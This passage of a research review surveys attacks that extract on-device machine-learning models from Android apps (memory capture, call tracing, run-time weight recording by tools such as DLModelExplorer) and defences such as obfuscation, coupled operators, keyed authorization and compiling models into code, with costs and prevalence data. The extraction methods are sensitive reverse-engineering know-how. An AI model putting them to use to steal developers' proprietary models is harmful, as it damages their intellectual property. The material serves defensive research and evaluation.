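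Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of incomplete models in *THEMIS*. Their tool extracts the model from a finished app and adds a hidden watermark, so that an app store can later recognise stolen copies. In their pilot study on several apps with encrypted models, Sun and colleagues' approach failed for nearly half the models. Often the captured model lacked metadata, such as the description of its inputs and outputs. In other cases the app used an unknown decryption function, so the buffer expected to hold the decrypted model contained no valid model.

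THEMIS deals with missing metadata by tracing function calls. It proceeds as follows.

1. It captures the model from memory in much the same way as ModelXtractor.
2. It makes the app run the model and records the calls that the app makes.
3. It picks out the calls connected with the encrypted model and captures the data objects that pass through them.
4. If an object contains LiteRT metadata, the tool adds the missing values to the captured model.
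5. It loads the completed model and runs it on random data to check that it works.

The researchers collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and identified 403 that used LiteRT. These apps contained 1,345 plain models and 21 encrypted ones. THEMIS extracted all the plain models and 19 of the encrypted ones (90.48 per cent). Sun and colleagues' method also extracted all the plain models, but only seven of the encrypted ones (33.33 per cent).

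This is a large improvement, but 21 models are a small sample, and all of them used a framework with a public format. The result is therefore weak evidence about the proprietary frameworks that were common in Sun and colleagues' test. The comparison also counts only usable models. Missing metadata was a common reason for failure, so the older method may have obtained the weights of some models it failed to extract in usable form.

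Extraction took about a minute for each of two of the encrypted apps that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. The model in one, a skin-cancer app, had incomplete metadata, and THEMIS supplied the missing part by tracing. The other app warns blind people of obstacles, and a heap search alone was enough to extract its model.

Huang and colleagues give no separate results for apps with obfuscated code. Tracing might be harder in an app that hides the calls between its own code and LiteRT, so the 90.48 per cent figure doesn't show how often the tool succeeds against obfuscation. Unknown decryption functions defeated the tool in some cases. A developer who writes an unusual decryption routine may therefore gain some protection, at least from a tool that has to work on many apps without help.

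Only 1.5 per cent of the models the researchers found were encrypted. The true share may be higher, because the researchers identified apps partly by the usual names of LiteRT files, and a developer who encrypts a model may also rename it. An attacker would not have needed tracing or memory capture to get most of these models.

### Making memory capture harder

An app that refuses to load its model when it detects instrumentation can also check whether the phone is rooted, that is, whether the user has full control of the operating system. Sun and colleagues could not instrument some of the Google Play apps they failed to analyse, but they don't say how many, or whether a deliberate check was responsible. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues warn about a similar defence, which ties a model to one app and checks the app's identity before use. The checks run on the attacker's phone, so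 the attacker can study, alter or instrument them.

Checks against repackaging are designed to catch modified apps, not to prevent model extraction. In the THEMIS test, they stopped the researchers from putting watermarked models back into some of the apps, but didn't stop anyone from taking the original models out.

DeMistify showed that a licence check doesn't stop an attacker who runs the original app. Sun and colleagues also found that developers left licence files unprotected in the package. They counted 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence, including one licence that 12 companies used.

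If an app manages its own memory with a custom allocator, the default strategy can't detect when the app releases a buffer. The JavaScript app posed a similar problem, which a heap search solved. ModelXtractor also has a strategy for custom allocators, but none of the 15 listed successes used it, so the study has no example of it working on a real app. The study also doesn't show whether a custom allocator caused any of the misses.

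An app can also wipe the buffer by overwriting the model before it calls `free`. ModelXtractor captured 12 models when their buffers were released, so their apps hadn't done this. If they had, the default strategy would have captured only empty buffers. An attacker could still have searched the heap for the model while the feature was in use. LiteRT normally reads the weights directly from the model's buffer, so the card scanner couldn't wipe it until the user had finished scanning. Neither Sun and colleagues nor the THEMIS researchers measured how much wiping helps.

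A more ambitious defence would decrypt the model in parts. The card scanner could decrypt one layer, use it and wipe it before decrypting the next, so the complete model would never be in memory at once. No buffer would then match the size of the encrypted file, and a single copy of the heap would contain only part of the model. But an attacker could record each part as it appeared and reassemble them, as TIRO did with the code of packed apps, which it collected method by method. The scanner would also have to decrypt the whole model again for every camera frame.

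Neither study tested this defence in ordinary memory. The nearest case is the lending app that had encrypted its models in layers, where the separate files made the model harder to identify but did not prevent extraction. The 2026 survey's classification of defences has no category for custom allocators or wiped buffers. Developers who use these measures have little published evidence to judge them by.

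All of these defences may still help against attacks on many apps at once. Nayan and colleagues describe memory capture as only partly automatic, because the attacker has to trigger the right feature and know how the framework stores a model. Sun and colleagues, for example, allowed up to two hours per app. A defence that adds manual work to each app could make a large collection of models laborious to steal, even if it barely delays someone who wants a particular one.

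### Hardware isolation

The defences above leave the decrypted model in memory that the attacker can read, but hardware isolation removes that access. On many Android phones, Arm's TrustZone divides the system into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world that Android can't inspect. If the card scanner decrypted and ran its model entirely in the secure world, an attacker with full control of Android would find only the encrypted file.

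The secure world usually has little memory, and it can't easily use the phone's graphics processor. Sun and colleagues found that 797 of their 1,468 apps, or 54 per cent, used that processor to speed up their models. Newer research systems ease these limits. Huang and colleagues' survey describes two of them. T-Slices brings a model into TrustZone one slice at a time and keeps the unused slices encrypted outside. TZ-LLM runs a language model in TrustZone with access to the phone's AI chip. TZ-LLM lengthened the wait for the first word by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent.

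Other systems keep only the most sensitive parts of a model in the secure world and disguise the weights they send to a faster processor outside. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered disguised weights from language models by comparing the directions of the weight vectors with those in public models, which developers often use as a starting point for training.

Most app developers can't easily use any of these systems. According to the survey, mobile platforms still lack widely adopted software for running models in isolation, because such software would have to support many model formats, frameworks and chips. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 vendors about leaked models, five replied, and one was waiting for hardware that could protect its models.

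Isolation also leaves model reuse possible, because an attacker can still call `readCard` as DeMistify would.

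## Changing the model file or compiling it into code

A copy of `card_digits.tflite` is useful to an attacker because the LiteRT format is publicly documented. The file lists every layer of the network, with its type, connections and weights. A developer who can't stop the attacker from copying the file can remove this information from it, or compile the whole model into code so that no model file remains.

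Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attacker gains from an unprotected model file in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. They extracted 244 LiteRT models from Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022. LiteRT can run a model but can't calculate its gradient, which shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. With the gradient, an attacker can find very small changes to a picture that make the model misread it.

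Existing conversion tools turned only 16 of the 244 models into a form that provides gradients. The researchers' tool, REOM, converted 92.6 per cent by correcting the errors that had stopped the other tools. Attacks prepared on the converted models succeeded 89.03 per cent of the time, compared with 10.23 per cent for attacks prepared on similar public models. The attacks prepared on converted models also needed changes only a hundredth of the size.

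Some of the converters' errors came from custom operations, layers that developers write themselves and that the converters have no rules for. The first defence turns every layer into a custom operation.

### Five changes to the file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that rewrites a LiteRT model and builds a modified LiteRT library to run it. The developer puts both in the app. The tool makes five changes.

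1. It gives each layer a random name. Two layers of the same type get different names.
2. It moves each layer's weights out of the model file and into the library code that runs the layer.
3. It replaces the recorded output shapes with false ones, which are either random or all the same as the largest shape in the model.
4. It adds false connections, called shortcuts, between layers.
5. It adds false layers.

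The modified library ignores the false information, so the model's answers stay the same. In a test with 1,000 random inputs, ten obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals.

The researchers' example is a convolution layer, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over a picture and records how strongly each patch matches it. The table shows part of the layer's entry in the model file before and after obfuscation. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as a picture or a set of weights.

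| Entry in the file | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Number 3, two-dimensional convolution | Number 32, a custom operation called `Fvsfxf` |
| Inputs | Tensors 3, 2 and 0 | Tensor 0 |
| Output | Tensor 1 | Tensor 1 |
| Settings | Labelled, for example a stride of 1 | Unlabelled numbers: 84, 0, 1, 3, 1 and so on |
| Name of a tensor | `conv2d_1/Relu` | `Fvsfxf` |

Tensors 3 and 2, which held the layer's weights, are no longer in the file. The library now supplies them. A much simplified version of the library's function for this layer might look like this.

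```cpp
void Fvsfxf_Eval(const float *input, float *output) {
    const float *weights = make_tensor(hidden_weights);
    Conv(settings, input, weights, output);
}
```

`make_tensor` stands for the LiteRT function that prepares a layer's weights, and `Conv` stands for the function that performs the convolution. An attacker who finds the model-loading call in such an app and saves the buffer passed to that call gets meaningless names and false connections, but not the weights.

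Compiling the model into code gives code obfuscation more to protect. In the original card scanner, obfuscation could only hide how the app reached a file, but here the library contains both the weights and the calculation. Zhou and colleagues recommend obfuscating the library's code for this reason. They call code obfuscation a well-developed technology but do not test it. Flattening `Fvsfxf_Eval` would disguise the order of its steps, but the function would still have to pass a long array of readable weights to `Conv`.

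### Tests with existing tools

Zhou and colleagues tried three conversion tools and a program that reads LiteRT's file format directly. Each worked on at least nine of the ten unprotected models but failed on every obfuscated one. However, each of the five changes was enough on its own to stop all four tools, even a false shortcut, which hides very little. The result therefore mainly shows that the tools can't process a non-standard file, and is weaker evidence of how well the file hides its contents.

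A fifth attack searches the internet for a public model that resembles the one in the app. It found the right match for eight of the ten unprotected models. Moving the weights into the library reduced this to two, and all five changes together reduced it to none. Renaming, false shapes, shortcuts and false layers had no effect on this attack when used separately.

The researchers also scored how similar two networks' structures are, from 0 to 1. With 30 false shortcuts and 30 false layers, an obfuscated model scored 0.67 on average against its original, which is within the normal range for two different models. MiDaS, the largest model in the test, still scored 0.92, so bigger networks need more false shortcuts and layers.

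A year later, in *DynaMO*, Zhou and colleagues conceded that two of the changes are weak. LiteRT has an official function that reports the true shapes of the data passing between layers, which reveals the false ones. An attacker can also delete the shortcuts one at a time and see whether the model still works.

### Reading the weights as the model runs

The remaining changes are harder to undo from the file alone, but the library has to use the true weights whenever the app runs the model. Zhou and colleagues built an attack tool, DLModelExplorer, that collects these weights while the model is running.

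The tool starts from the file that the app passes in the model-loading call. LiteRT uses a layer's name to find the code that runs it, so the file has to contain the name `Fvsfxf`, which also appears in the library's functions. LiteRT prepares the weights the same way in each layer's function, so the attacker has to recognise only one step from the public source, called `make_tensor` in the example. The tool works as follows.

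1. It runs the model on made-up inputs and records which functions with a layer's name in their own name are executed.
2. It intercepts the step that prepares the weights, and saves them.
3. It replaces each layer's calculation in turn with one that copies the input to the output. If the result stays the same, the layer is false.
4. It works out the type of each remaining layer.

For a layer with weights, the fourth step relies on the shapes of the data. In a convolution, for example, the height of the output is

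*H*<sub>out</sub> = ⌊(*H*<sub>in</sub> + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1) / *S* + 1⌋,

where *K* is the height of the filter, *P* the number of rows added at each edge of the picture, *D* the spacing between the filter's rows, and *S* the stride, or how far the filter moves each time. If the picture is 224 pixels high, *K* is 3, *S* is 2, and *P* and *D* are both 1, the output is 112 pixels high. Other types of layer would produce a different shape from the same input and weights. For a layer without weights, DLModelExplorer tries known operations until one gives the same output.

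On ten models protected by ModelObfuscator, the tool recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights to within 0.0001. It correctly classified 99.89 per cent of the layers as real or false, and identified the type of 98.39 per cent of the real ones. An attacker would need 5 to 20 minutes for each model.

These results are for a library that still had its function names, which the first step relies on. Zhou and colleagues report no test on a library with stripped names or obfuscated code. They built the tool on Pin, an Intel framework for instrumenting running programs, so an attacker would probably have to adapt it for the ARM processors in most phones.

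Another defence, from the MindSpore framework, obfuscates the model so that it gives correct answers only if the app supplies an extra argument. An attacker can unpack the app and look for the argument in the code that calls the model. Obfuscating that code might delay an attacker, but they can easily record the argument when the app passes it at run time.

### Coupled operators

Zhou and colleagues designed DynaMO so that the weights in memory would also be wrong. DynaMO multiplies the weights of one layer, or operator, by a random number *a* and compensates for this in the weights of a later one. Suppose that two layers each work on a single number:

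*y* = 2*x* + 1 and *z* = 3*y* + 4.

If *a* is 0.5, DynaMO changes them to

*y′* = *x* + 0.5 and *z* = 6*y′* + 4.

Both versions give *z* = 6*x* + 7, but an attacker who reads the weights from memory finds 1 and 6 instead of 2 and 3. No separate correction step reveals the change, because the correction is part of the second layer's weights.

Most image networks have a non-linear step between their layers called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A common version also limits large numbers, for example to 6. DynaMO can still compensate after such a step if *a* is between 0 and 1 and the network applies the limit again afterwards. For example, the limit reduces an original value of 8 to 6. With *a* = 0.5, the value becomes 4 instead, which passes unchanged. Doubling it gives 8, and the second limit reduces this to 6.

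DynaMO also uses its false layers for the compensation. They now affect the result, so DLModelExplorer can no longer detect them by replacing them with a copying function.

| Measure, averaged over ten models | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Layers correctly classified as real or false | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Layer types identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |

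The third row makes the improvement look larger than it was. For MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, the rate fell from 96.77 to 49.18 per cent. These figures match 30 correct answers for 31 real layers, then 30 for 61 layers once DLModelExplorer could no longer exclude 30 false ones. If that is how the rates were calculated, the tool identified as many real layers as before. DynaMO had more effect on PoseNet, where the tool identified the types of only 26.19 per cent of the layers, although it correctly classified 57.89 per cent as real or false.

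How much the result in the first row matters depends on what the attacker wants. Zhou and colleagues count a weight as protected if it differs from the original, but they also prove that a network with the altered weights gives the same outputs. In the example above, an attacker who copied both altered layers would have a working model and could calculate its gradient, but would also have to copy the false layers and work out what each one does. DynaMO therefore makes the original weights harder to obtain, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents someone from building a working copy.

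### Compensation that needs a key

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, address part of this weakness with a scheme called KeyObf. Like ModelObfuscator, it renames the layers, disguises the structure and stores the weights as constants in a custom library. It also couples layers as DynaMO does, but splits each correction into two factors. For example, if KeyObf multiplies a layer's weights by 0.25, the later correction is 4. The library might contain one factor, 0.2, and the other, 20, would come from an encrypted credential issued to each authorised user.

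When the researchers bypassed the credential check, the model gave invalid answers because the second factors were missing. They then tried to find the factors by trial and error, using 100 labelled pictures and up to 2,000 attempts. The search restored at least 90 per cent of the model's original accuracy in all three trials with 10 unknown factors, but in none with 44 or more.

The scheme assumes that authorised users follow the rules, although they may examine the model out of curiosity. On a phone, the attacker is usually an authorised user, because he has installed the app and it must work for him. The library decrypts the factors on his device and multiplies by them during every run, so he could try to record them. Song and colleagues leave protecting the factors on the device to future work.

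They also suggest, in a single sentence, obfuscating the custom library's code to make such recording harder, but they report no test of this. Their measurements with DLModelExplorer concern the weights, of which the tool recovered 48.9 per cent from KeyObf, 51.6 per cent from DynaMO and 97.76 per cent from ModelObfuscator. The last two figures are close to those reported by DynaMO's designers, which is confirmation from a separate team, although it used the same attack tool.

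### Programs with no model file

All these schemes still give LiteRT a model file. CustomDLCoder, the tool presented in *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024), removes both the file and the call that loads it. It uses the following steps to generate a C++ program that performs one model's calculations.

1. It reads the model file and lists the operations.
2. It finds the source code for each operation in LiteRT. LiteRT has several versions of most operations, for different processors and types of number, and the tool copies only the one the model needs.
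3. It adds the weights and settings from the model file.
4. It fills in settings that LiteRT normally chooses at run time, such as whether to keep certain data in a cache. It tries the possible combinations until the program gives almost the same outputs as the original model on 100 random inputs.
5. It compiles the result.

For the card scanner, the generated code might contain a function like this one, with only two layers.

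```cpp
void read_digits(const float *image, float *digits) {
    Conv(settings_1, image, weights_1, middle);
    FullyConnected(settings_2, middle, weights_2, digits);
}
```

An attacker searching for a model-loading call would find none, because the program doesn't read a model or build an interpreter. ModelXtractor's search for a decrypted model file in memory would fail for the same reason.

The researchers tested this with Xu and colleagues' search tool, which looks for model files and framework keywords. It found all 11 test models both in their original form and after ModelObfuscator had changed them, because each app still contained a `.tflite` file. It found none of the programs from CustomDLCoder, and conversion tools couldn't be used on them because there was no file to convert.

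The generated programs still contain the weights, however. The program generated from GPT-2, a language model, takes up 308.9 megabytes, most of it weights. Since CustomDLCoder copies its functions from LiteRT, an attacker could look for matching functions, as in `libcardscan.so`. `Conv` needs the address of its weights whenever it runs, so an attacker who found it could record its arguments and collect the weights of each layer. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the researchers didn't run DLModelExplorer on their programs.

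*Model-less Is the Best Model* suggests obfuscating the generated code, which would make the comparison harder, but it does not measure separately how much this would help.

### Compiled models and decompilers

Model compilers such as TVM and GLOW also turn a network into machine code, mainly to make it run faster. They generate new low-level code for each operation, whereas CustomDLCoder reuses LiteRT's. According to *Model-less Is the Best Model*, TVM can pack everything into one library, but the library still needs a description of the network and its weights, which an attacker can extract.

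NNReverse, a decompiler that Chen and colleagues published in 2022, can turn TVM's low-level code back into a high-level description of the network. The CustomDLCoder paper cites this result without reproducing it, and leaves NNReverse out of its own tests because the tool works only on TVM. CustomDLCoder got a perfect score against reverse engineering because the available tools didn't apply to its programs, not because a decompiler had been run on them and failed.

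NeuroDeX identified nearly all the operations in unobfuscated code from TVM and GLOW, though a usable copy of a model also needs the right weights and connections. The result may not apply to CustomDLCoder, whose functions come from a different source, but it shows that compiling a model doesn't in itself make its structure unreadable.

Compilation can also change a model's answers slightly. On the 11 test models, TVM's largest errors averaged about 0.0001, while CustomDLCoder's programs had none.

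### Time, memory and size

The table compares each protected model with the same model in ordinary LiteRT. The percentages come from published averages over 10 models for ModelObfuscator and DynaMO, 6 for KeyObf, and 11 for CustomDLCoder. The tests used a Xiaomi 11 Pro phone.

| Method | Time per input | Memory | Size of library and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | +1.3% to +2.8% on a workstation; +0.5% on a phone | +20% to +25% | +3 to +60 MB |
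| DynaMO | +4.0% on a workstation; +1.2% on a phone | +28% | Not reported |
| KeyObf | +88% on a workstation | Not reported | Not reported |
| CustomDLCoder | −21.8% on a workstation; −24.3% on a phone | −68.8% on a workstation; −36.0% on a phone | −44% |

ModelObfuscator increases the size of the library by 9 to 126 megabytes, mostly because each renamed layer needs its own code. This is partly offset because the model file shrinks to a few kilobytes. Most of the extra memory goes to the false layers. Average memory use was 64.5 megabytes with no false layers or shortcuts, and 81.9 megabytes with 30 false layers. A developer can save memory by adding fewer false layers, but this makes the model's structure easier to recognise.

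Song and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns for the two older methods. On their six models, ModelObfuscator increased the running time by 61 per cent and DynaMO by 86 per cent. The key in KeyObf added almost nothing to this, so most of KeyObf's slowdown comes from the techniques it shares with the older methods.

The researchers don't explain why their figures differ so much from the earlier ones, but the choice of models may be part of the reason. Their models classify pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so each layer has little to calculate and any fixed delay per layer matters more. The smallest model in the DynaMO study, LeNet, fits this explanation. Its time on the workstation rose from 2.1 to 2.9 milliseconds, or 38 per cent. A developer with a small model like the card scanner's should probably measure the slowdown on a phone before relying on the lower figures.

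CustomDLCoder saves time and memory because its programs don't have to read a model file or choose between versions of an operation. Most of the average gain in speed comes from the two largest models, GPT-2 and MiDaS. Without them, the average time saved on the phone falls from 24.3 to about 11 per cent. PoseNet became slightly slower. The developer also has to generate and compile a new program whenever the model changes, whereas an ordinary app can download a new model file.

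### What the attacker can still do

Only CustomDLCoder does much to stop someone from locating the model-loading call, because it removes the call. ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and KeyObf leave the call in place and make the model file it loads less useful to an attacker.

All four methods make model extraction harder, at least for an attacker who relies on standard tools. ModelObfuscator offers little protection against an attacker who can instrument the library. DynaMO hides many of the original weights from such an attacker, who may still be able to recover a working equivalent. KeyObf could stop someone who has only the app's files and no credential. The evidence for CustomDLCoder is the weakest of the four, because no published attack has targeted its programs.

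None of the four prevents model reuse, because the attacker can call `readCard` without knowing whether it uses LiteRT, an obfuscated copy of LiteRT, or generated code. KeyObf does not work without a credential, but the attacker's own copy of the app has one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ModelObfuscator can't stop attacks that use only a model's answers, though they consider such attacks less effective than those that use its weights.

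Researchers have put more effort into preventing theft than into preventing manipulation. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the defences they found were meant to protect the model as intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs altered to fool a model, but they found no defence paper that dealt with these attacks.

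CustomDLCoder might still hinder large-scale reuse. A generated program may contain far fewer error messages than LiteRT does, so DeMistify, which searches for those messages, could miss the app. That would do little against an attacker who has already chosen the app.

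## What obfuscation costs the developer, and how many use it

Most of the popular Android apps contain some obfuscated code, but the app's own developer often didn't obfuscate it. Estimates for Google Play range from about 3 per cent of all apps to more than 90 per cent of the most popular ones, depending largely on what the researchers counted.

### How many apps contain obfuscated code

The highest figures come from Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*. They analysed 548,967 APKs collected in 2018 and 2023 and classed 56 per cent as obfuscated. The share was much higher among top apps, ranked by downloads and then by ratings.

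| Rank on Google Play | Obfuscated, 2018 | Obfuscated, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Top 10,000 | 85.2% | 81.9% |
| Top 30,000 | 74.4% | 73.7% |
| Below the top 30,000 | 53.4% | 61.9% |

Only the apps below the top 30,000 became more likely to contain obfuscated code between the two collections.

The researchers trained a classifier on open-source apps they had built with and without obfuscation. It uses 37 features of an app's DEX bytecode, such as the share of class names with only one letter, the share of strings with special characters, and how often certain instructions occur. On apps outside its training data, it missed 12 to 15 per cent of the obfuscated ones and raised no false alarms. But those tests included only 29 unobfuscated apps, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

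The study's figures for individual techniques are less reliable. Niroshan and colleagues report altered control flow in 81 per cent of the obfuscated apps and encrypted strings in 63 per cent. But they also report that 41 per cent of these apps were obfuscated with ProGuard, which they say can do neither, so neither share should exceed 59 per cent. The discrepancy may arise because some apps contain libraries that another tool had obfuscated, and the classifiers probably made mistakes too. The study is therefore better evidence of how many apps use renaming than of how many use stronger techniques.

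### Whose code it is

Niroshan and colleagues classify each app as a whole, so a single library could make an app count as obfuscated. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play* (2018), Wermke, Reaves and colleagues tried to separate the developer's code from the libraries. Their tool generates names in the same order as ProGuard (a, b, c and so on) and checks whether the app's names fit that pattern.

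"A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play" found renamed code in 64.51 per cent of 1,762,868 free apps. Only 24.92 per cent had renamed code in their main package, which the developer must have written. Most of the difference came from a few popular libraries, especially Google's libraries for advertising and other services. Of the 160 apps with more than 100 million downloads, only half had renamed code in the main package.

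Neither way of counting measures how many developers have hidden the call that loads a model, which may be in the main package, a commercial SDK or a native library. Wermke and colleagues' method would also work less well today, because the newest versions of R8 move classes out of their packages.

An app that counts as obfuscated may still be mostly readable. *LLMAID* (2025), a study that identifies AI features in Android apps, found that in the median app, 12 per cent of the Java file names and 20 per cent of the folder names were obfuscated.

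### Packers and commercial obfuscators

Quarkslab's article on the survey by Blazquez and Tapiador gives much lower figures, because the two researchers counted only apps that matched the signatures of 28 protection products. They don't appear to have counted ordinary renaming by ProGuard or R8. They found a packer, obfuscator or other protector in 96,169 of the 2,450,338 APKs they analysed, or about 4 per cent.

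| Source of the apps | With a packer | With an obfuscator |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AppGallery | 43% | 21% |
| Qihoo 360 | 40% | 22% |
| Baidu | 25% | 57% |
| Google Play | 0.59% | 2.65% |
| F-Droid (open-source apps) | 0% | 0% |
| Pre-installed on phones | 0.03% | 0.25% |

The overall figure of 4 per cent is a poor guide to apps that people download, because more than half the collection came pre-installed on phones. Without those, the share is about 9 per cent, though the remaining apps include malware. On Google Play, the researchers found obfuscators in 7.07 per cent of finance apps and 5.71 per cent of games. A face login or card scanner in a banking app is therefore more likely than most on-device models to be protected this way.

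Signature-based detection misses tools that have no signature, so the true shares are probably higher. Quarkslab's author leaves open whether the gap between the Chinese stores and Google Play is real or partly due to which tools have signatures.

The researchers found Obfuscator-LLVM, the most common obfuscator, in 21,696 apps, less than 1 per cent of the collection. It matters more for model loaders than the other obfuscators do because it rewrites native code.

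### Running time and file size

Renaming doesn't slow a program down or make it larger. Wermke and colleagues call ProGuard one of very few security tools that are free and also improve a program's performance.

Encrypted strings and packed code take time to decrypt. Wermke and colleagues warn that decrypting whole classes can slow an app considerably, but they don't measure the effect. Nobody appears to have published start-up times or energy use for an app with an obfuscated model loader.

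Virtualization adds by far the most overhead of any obfuscation technique. *XuanJia* (January 2026) presents a virtualizing obfuscator of the same name, which made test programs run 120 to 337 times slower. Tigress, an older tool, slowed them by 42 to 247 times. Its slowdown was smaller because it works on source code, which the compiler can still optimise afterwards. Two commercial tools, VMProtect and Code Virtualizer, also made files up to 234 times larger.

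None of these tests used an Android app. The largest size increases probably come from adding a whole interpreter to a small program, so a native library that already contains LiteRT should grow by a much smaller factor.

Obfuscation can also slow and enlarge programs written in JavaScript, the language that ran the models in one of the apps Sun and colleagues attacked. *JSProtect* (2025) tested obfuscators on games that run inside the Chinese app WeChat. Conventional tools often slowed the games more than the researchers considered acceptable on a phone, and made the code much larger. *JSProtect* also introduces a competing tool, so its designers had an interest in showing the others' weaknesses.

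### Why placement matters

Even a very large slowdown may be harmless in code that runs once. If loading the model normally takes time *L* and each camera frame takes time *I*, the time to read a card from *n* frames is

*T* = *s*<sub>*L*</sub> *L* + *n* *s*<sub>*I*</sub> *I*,

where *s*<sub>*L*</sub> and *s*<sub>*I*</sub> are the factors by which obfuscation slows each part. Only the second term grows with the number of frames.

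Suppose the card scanner needs 30 frames, and each takes 20 milliseconds. The original times in the table are invented, as is the assumption that flattening makes code three times slower. For virtualization, the table uses XuanJia's lowest figure, 120 times slower.

| Part of the scanner | Original | Flattened | Virtualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load`, apart from its decryption loop | 0.05 ms | 0.15 ms | 6 ms |
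| The decryption loop in `load` | 2 ms | 6 ms | 240 ms |
| Calculations for 30 frames | 600 ms | 1,800 ms | 72,000 ms |

Virtualizing the first part would add 6 milliseconds, which no user would notice, but virtualizing the calculations would make the user wait 72 seconds. Keeping the processor busy that long would also use far more battery.

The decryption loop falls in between because it runs only once per scan but repeats the same instruction for every byte of the model. A developer could virtualize the rest of `load` and leave the loop as ordinary code, but an attacker could then read how the decryption works.

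The choice is harder for programs generated by CustomDLCoder, where the code worth hiding is the inference code itself. The developer could virtualize `read_digits`, which passes the weights to each layer, but not the functions that do the mathematics. If `read_digits` takes 0.03 milliseconds per frame to run its own instructions, virtualizing it would add about 3.6 milliseconds, or 18 per cent of the time it takes to process a frame.

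### Apps that stop working

An obfuscator can also break an app. Hammad, Garcia and Malek ran seven tools on 3,000 harmless and 3,000 malicious apps for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations on Android* (2018). Many attempts failed to produce a valid app. ProGuard succeeded with 46 per cent of the apps it received, Allatori with 44 per cent and DashO with 30 per cent.

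The researchers then chose 250 apps and tried to install the version of each app that each tool produced. They sent 1,000 random taps and other events to each original app and to each version that installed, then compared which components ran and which errors occurred.

| Tool | Installed, of 250 | Same components and errors | Also in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarsigner | 249 | 248 | 150 |
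| Apktool | 249 | 246 | 154 |
| ProGuard | 248 | 237 | 131 |
| Allatori | 213 | 188 | 122 |
| DroidChameleon | 249 | 83 | 31 |
| ADAM | 84 | 67 | 46 |
| DashO | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a better guide than the last, which Hammad and colleagues emphasise. In the middle column, 96 per cent of the installed ProGuard apps and 88 per cent of the Allatori apps behaved like the originals. In the last column, the best tool kept only 62 per cent of the 250 apps unchanged, but that tool was Apktool, which just takes an app apart and puts it back together. Jarsigner only gives an app a new signature, yet the order changed in 99 of 249 apps. Most of the changes in order under ProGuard are therefore probably noise.

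A developer would probably have fewer failures than the researchers, who had no source code and had to convert finished apps back into Java bytecode before most of the tools could process them. Allatori's makers blamed this conversion for one common error. A developer obfuscates the app while building it and can add keep rules when something breaks. DashO's 49 failures all produced the same error, which suggests a single fault in the process.

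However, random taps may never open a payment screen, so an app could have passed this test even if its card scanner no longer loaded the model. A developer who obfuscates a loader should test the feature that uses it in the release version.

Obfuscation tools still fail on some finished apps. *Improving Android Malware Detection Through Data Augmentation Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) used the free tool Obfuscapk, and some of the tool's transformations failed on some apps for unknown reasons.

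Obfuscation can also lead antivirus programs to flag harmless apps as malicious. In Hammad and colleagues' study, AVG flagged 307 harmless apps after a tool had replaced their direct calls with reflection. Only 1,487 apps in the study, including the malicious ones, had been changed this way.

### Keeping an obfuscated app working

Developers also have to spend time on configuration. Wermke and colleagues surveyed 308 Android developers, of whom 148 had obfuscated at least one app. Among those who explained why they had left an app unobfuscated, 81 saw no reason to protect it. Another 52 had tried and given up because ProGuard was too complicated or they couldn't get something, such as a third-party library, to work.

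The researchers then asked 70 developers to configure ProGuard for two sample apps. Most managed the simple one, but 78 per cent failed on the more realistic one. Across the experiment, 38 per cent wrongly believed they had succeeded. A developer can check by decompiling the finished app, and 48 of the 69 survey participants who described their method did so. Six others assumed the obfuscation had worked if Android Studio gave no warnings.

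Obfuscation makes crash reports harder to use. If the card scanner fails on a customer's phone, the report may give the error's location only as method `a` of class `b`. To recover the original names, the developer needs the mapping file from that exact version of the app, and so has to keep one for every release. Interpreting a crash in a stripped native library requires a copy of the library with its debugging symbols. Some library developers seem to accept weaker obfuscation to avoid these problems. Wermke and colleagues found that library developers removed debugging information less often than they renamed classes, and suggest that keeping it helps developers who use the libraries.

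Framework updates can break a working configuration. If a new version of LiteRT calls another Java method from native code, the developer may need a new keep rule to prevent a crash like MediaPipe's, which would appear only in release builds. A developer who has deleted LiteRT's error messages, or changed the identifier in its model files, must repeat those changes in every new version.

### Why use it anyway

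The mobile security standard from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, treats resistance to reverse engineering as a supplement to an app's other security controls, not a replacement for them. Similarly, Niroshan and colleagues encourage developers to obfuscate but warn against treating obfuscation as a security solution. Under this advice, a company could reasonably obfuscate the loader of a fraud-detection model, but its fraud checks shouldn't depend on the model staying secret.

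Companies that sell protection argue more strongly for obfuscation. *Android App Obfuscation*, a guide from one such vendor, quotes the 92.5 and 61.9 per cent figures from Niroshan and colleagues' study and concludes that top developers treat obfuscation as a basic requirement. *Protect Sensitive Data Using Code Obfuscation in Android Apps*, from Apriorit, which sells software development services, uses the same study to call obfuscation a "first line of defense". Quarkslab also has a commercial interest, since its article's author works on the company's protection product, though he did the research for his doctorate.

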